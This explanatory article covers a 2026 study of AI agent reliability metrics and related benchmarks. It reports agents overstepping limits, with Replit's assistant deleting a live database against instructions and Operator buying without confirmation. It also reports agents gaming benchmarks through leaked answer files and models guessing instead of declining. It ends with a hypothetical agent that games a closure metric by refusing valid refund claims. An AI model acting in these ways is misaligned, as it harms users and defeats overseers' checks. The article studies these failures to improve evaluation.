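The delivery robot's makers can list the conditions it works in and define a failed crossing, but people who use software agents can rarely do either. A software agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, and the model chooses each step until it treats the task as finished. An airline might let an agent handle refunds, while a researcher might give the same agent a browser and ask it almost anything.

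*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the classical definition of reliability does not transfer directly to AI agents. The definition needs a clear notion of failure, but it is unclear whether an agent has failed if it issues the right refund after skipping the identity check. It also needs an operational profile, but nobody can list all the web pages and instructions an agent will meet. Finally, it needs stated operating conditions, and hardly anyone writes an operational design domain for an agent. An agent may also act differently from one run to the next on the same task.

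Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a tribunal made the airline pay damages. An agent could make any of these mistakes and still have a high average success rate, which is usually the only figure that benchmarks report.

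### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues offer measurements of reliability that people can use now, and don't try to redefine the term. They base the measurements on concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1 with 1 the best, fall into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
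| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio after someone rewords the task |
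| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both of the above in one number |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Two runs can have the same action mix but a different action order. If an agent searches, opens a file and calculates in one run, and opens the file, searches and calculates in another, its action mix scores 1 because both runs contain the same actions in the same proportions. Its action order scores only 0.33 because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps.

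The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The score excludes safety because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well the other 99% of the time.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs. The first always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. The second has a 90% chance of success on every task. For T tasks, if p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which an agent solves task t, its outcome consistency is

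C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| | Same 90% of tasks | 90% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five runs | 90% | 99.999% |
| Five successes in five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Researchers write the second row as pass@5 and the third as pass^5. The two measures rank the agents in opposite orders, and the job determines which measure matters. A programmer with a good automatic test can run the second agent until the test passes, and will solve nearly every task. An airline passenger gets only one run, and with the second agent, two passengers with identical claims may get different answers. The first agent suits the airline better because staff can find out which tasks it fails and handle those themselves.

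The value of 0.64 assumes a very large number of runs. With five runs per task, the second agent would score 0.71 on average, and even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, because small samples tend to look more uniform than the behaviour they are drawn from.

### How the study tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one short correct answer. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated passenger and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

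OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers. They also had another model reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In further runs, they made tools fail and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

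The tests needed repairs. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, describes three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers: a file in a folder they could open, a file path that gave away the benchmark's name, and copies on the web, which some agents went straight to. The researchers closed all three. They also found that agents had been failing every spreadsheet task because a piece of software was missing. Both kinds of flaw distort accuracy. They can also make an agent look more consistent than it is, because an agent that always finds the answers or always lacks the software gets the same result every time.

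The original formula for outcome consistency also had a mistake. It gave a task zero unless all five runs succeeded or all five failed, so four successes out of five scored the same as two. Readers pointed this out, and the final version uses the formula above.

### Consistency has improved least

Averaged over both benchmarks, the models' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability, which were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. In late November 2026 the dashboard had no models released after May, so these results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

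Three models show the pattern. Their scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its τ-bench pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs in which one succeeds and the other fails is 0.625 × (1 − C).

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
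|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA: pairs of runs that disagree | 10% | 26% | 25% |
| τ-bench: accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench: pairs of runs that disagree | 15% | 13% | 11% |

Accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but two runs of the same task still disagreed almost as often. Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest of the 15 models, is as consistent on GAIA as the three at the top of the table because it nearly always fails.

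On GAIA, every model scored higher for its mix of actions than for their order. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the order. Its resource score of 0.61 means that cost and time typically varied by about half their average. A task that costs $1 on average could easily cost 50 cents or $1.50, which makes it harder for a company to set a budget.

### Robustness and safety

Most models coped well with broken tools, and many scored 1.00 for it on GAIA. The test was mild, however. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but their published pseudocode retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one faulty call in ten stays broken, so the agent faces a failure in about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would meet no failure in about four tasks out of five. The researchers say they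 covered only some of the disruptions that agents meet in use.

Rewording the task hurt performance more. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive model lost about a third of its successes when the same request was written in sloppier English. On τ-bench the best models lost little. The researchers think this is because a customer service agent has few valid actions to choose from, while an agent on the open web can run an entirely different search after slightly misreading a request.

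To measure safety, the researchers had a language model check the records of each run for broken rules. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and Claude 3 Haiku in 64%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. GPT-5.5 did no better than the older GPT-5.2, which broke rules in about 5% of tasks, though a difference of one percentage point is not meaningful with only 26 tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the language model checking the records can also make mistakes.

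### Does the agent know when it has failed?

The study uses "predictability" to mean the agent's own estimate of whether it succeeded, while the Red Cross uses the word to mean a user's ability to foresee the agent's actions. An agent could rate its results perfectly even if its user could not foresee what it would do next. The agents gave their ratings after finishing, so the ratings can help a user decide which results to check but not which tasks to hand over. Consistency of outcomes and actions is closer to what a user means by predictability.

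If cᵢ is the agent's confidence on task i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the study's version of the Brier score over N tasks is

P = 1 − (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Two agents can both be perfectly calibrated and succeed at 90 out of 100 tasks, yet state different levels of confidence. One might state 90% confidence on every task. The other might state 100% on 80 tasks and succeed at all of them, then state 50% on the other 20 and succeed at half.

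| | Always 90% | 100% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination (ties count half) | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Brier score | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Failures found by checking the 20 least confident results | 2 on average | All 10 |

Someone checking the second agent's work finds five times as many failures for the same effort, but the two agents' Brier scores are close. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score for predictability in their overall score, so their separate discrimination figures deserve more attention than the overall score.

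The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent with no information about individual tasks that always stated its true average success rate would score 0.75 if that rate were 50%, and 0.91 if it were 90%. The last column shows this baseline for judging real models.

| | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Always stating the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: Claude 3 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
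| GAIA: GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GAIA: GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Calibration has clearly improved. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence on GAIA was wrong by 62 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.5's by 12. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 does slightly worse than GPT-5.2. Claude 3 Haiku's discrimination score of 0.41 on τ-bench is worse than chance, so it tended to be more confident when it had failed.

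On τ-bench, even GPT-5.5's confidence estimates get a Brier score barely better than a user could get by always predicting the model's average success rate from past results. Its confidence still helps users choose which results to check, but less than its good calibration might suggest.

### Easy questions asked more than once

If agents are inconsistent partly because their tasks are hard, they should be consistent on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each is a single question answered without tools, so a wrong answer comes from the model and not from an outside failure such as a broken website.

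The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they solved something in every family. Requiring consistent success across repeated tries and variants lowered the average to 86%, and the weakest highlighted model to 19%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

A 3% error rate on each try largely explains the fall to 86%. Four independent answers that are each correct 97% of the time are all correct only 89% of the time. Even a small error rate can therefore make a model unreliable in repeated use, which is easy to overlook when its single-try score is 97%.

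The exam results are weak evidence of how often models fail at ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Choosing questions this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but like the searches testers use to find a robot's failures, it can't give a failure rate for everyday use.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

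When an agent can't answer a question correctly, declining to answer is often the most useful response. *AA-Omniscience*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions. A correct answer adds points, a wrong one deducts them, and declining leaves the score unchanged. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

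The leading models of spring 2026 differed widely. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the questions that the company used until October.

A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in early September, 1%, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. Models that know a lot can still guess. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at that time, 67%, but its net score was 43, so it must have answered about 24 of every 100 questions wrong. Comparisons over time need care because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, which lowered most models' net scores.

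A well-calibrated model can also guess often. GPT-5.5 guessed far more often than the other two models from that spring, yet it has the second-best calibration of the 15 models on the Princeton dashboard. The tasks were different, which may explain some of this. A model might also rate an answer as doubtful when asked, but give it anyway when nobody asks. An airline that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to a person should test this directly rather than infer it from a calibration score.

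### Will better models be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy unless a model is always right. Some people see no need for this because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but real agents are far from that point, and researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks.

For a fixed set of tasks, the objection is stronger than that reply allows. Outcome consistency tends to fall and then rise as an agent improves. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent whose success rate rose from 10% to 50% to 90% would score 0.64, then 0, then 0.64. An agent that succeeded at random on 12.9% of runs, Claude 3 Haiku's rate on GAIA, would still have a five-run score of about 0.64, while one that succeeded at random on 62.8%, GPT-5.5's rate, would score only 0.25. The flat consistency scores on GAIA may therefore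 reflect models being in the middle of this curve rather than a lasting obstacle. At 99% accuracy, outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.96. Progress on easy tasks also seems fast, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant gains on the exam within six months.

But as agents improve, people give them harder tasks and check less of their work. An agent that handles 100 refunds a day with 99% accuracy has only a 37% chance of getting through a day without a mistake. The researchers point out that how much this matters depends on whether anybody reviews the agent's work. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably 10% of the time can be useful to a programmer who reads every change, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in an agent that acts alone.

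### When a high score is not what the user wants

Consistency can be a drawback. Someone asking for party ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck where a more flexible one would find another way. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out or reweight the metrics that don't fit their purpose. That is reasonable, although a supplier could use the same freedom to leave out metrics its agent does badly on.

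Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for general conclusions. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The researchers ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might change the results. GPT-5.5's overall reliability also differs between the benchmarks, at 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

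An airline could learn more from its own records. It might first state a domain for the agent, such as refunds of up to $500 on its own flights, with a person handling the rest. It could then run the agent five times on each of several hundred past requests in a copy of its booking system, and count the failures for each kind of request. This would give it a rough failure envelope for its own use. It would have to repeat these tests whenever the model, the tools or the refund policy changed.

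It would also have to define success correctly. Suppose the airline counts a request as solved when the agent closes it within five minutes, and the agent learns to close difficult claims by refusing them. If it did this in every run, however passengers worded their claims, and stated its confidence accurately, it would score close to 1 for consistency, robustness and predictability while denying people refunds they were owed. The agent would pass verification but fail validation, and repeating the test would not reveal the problem.
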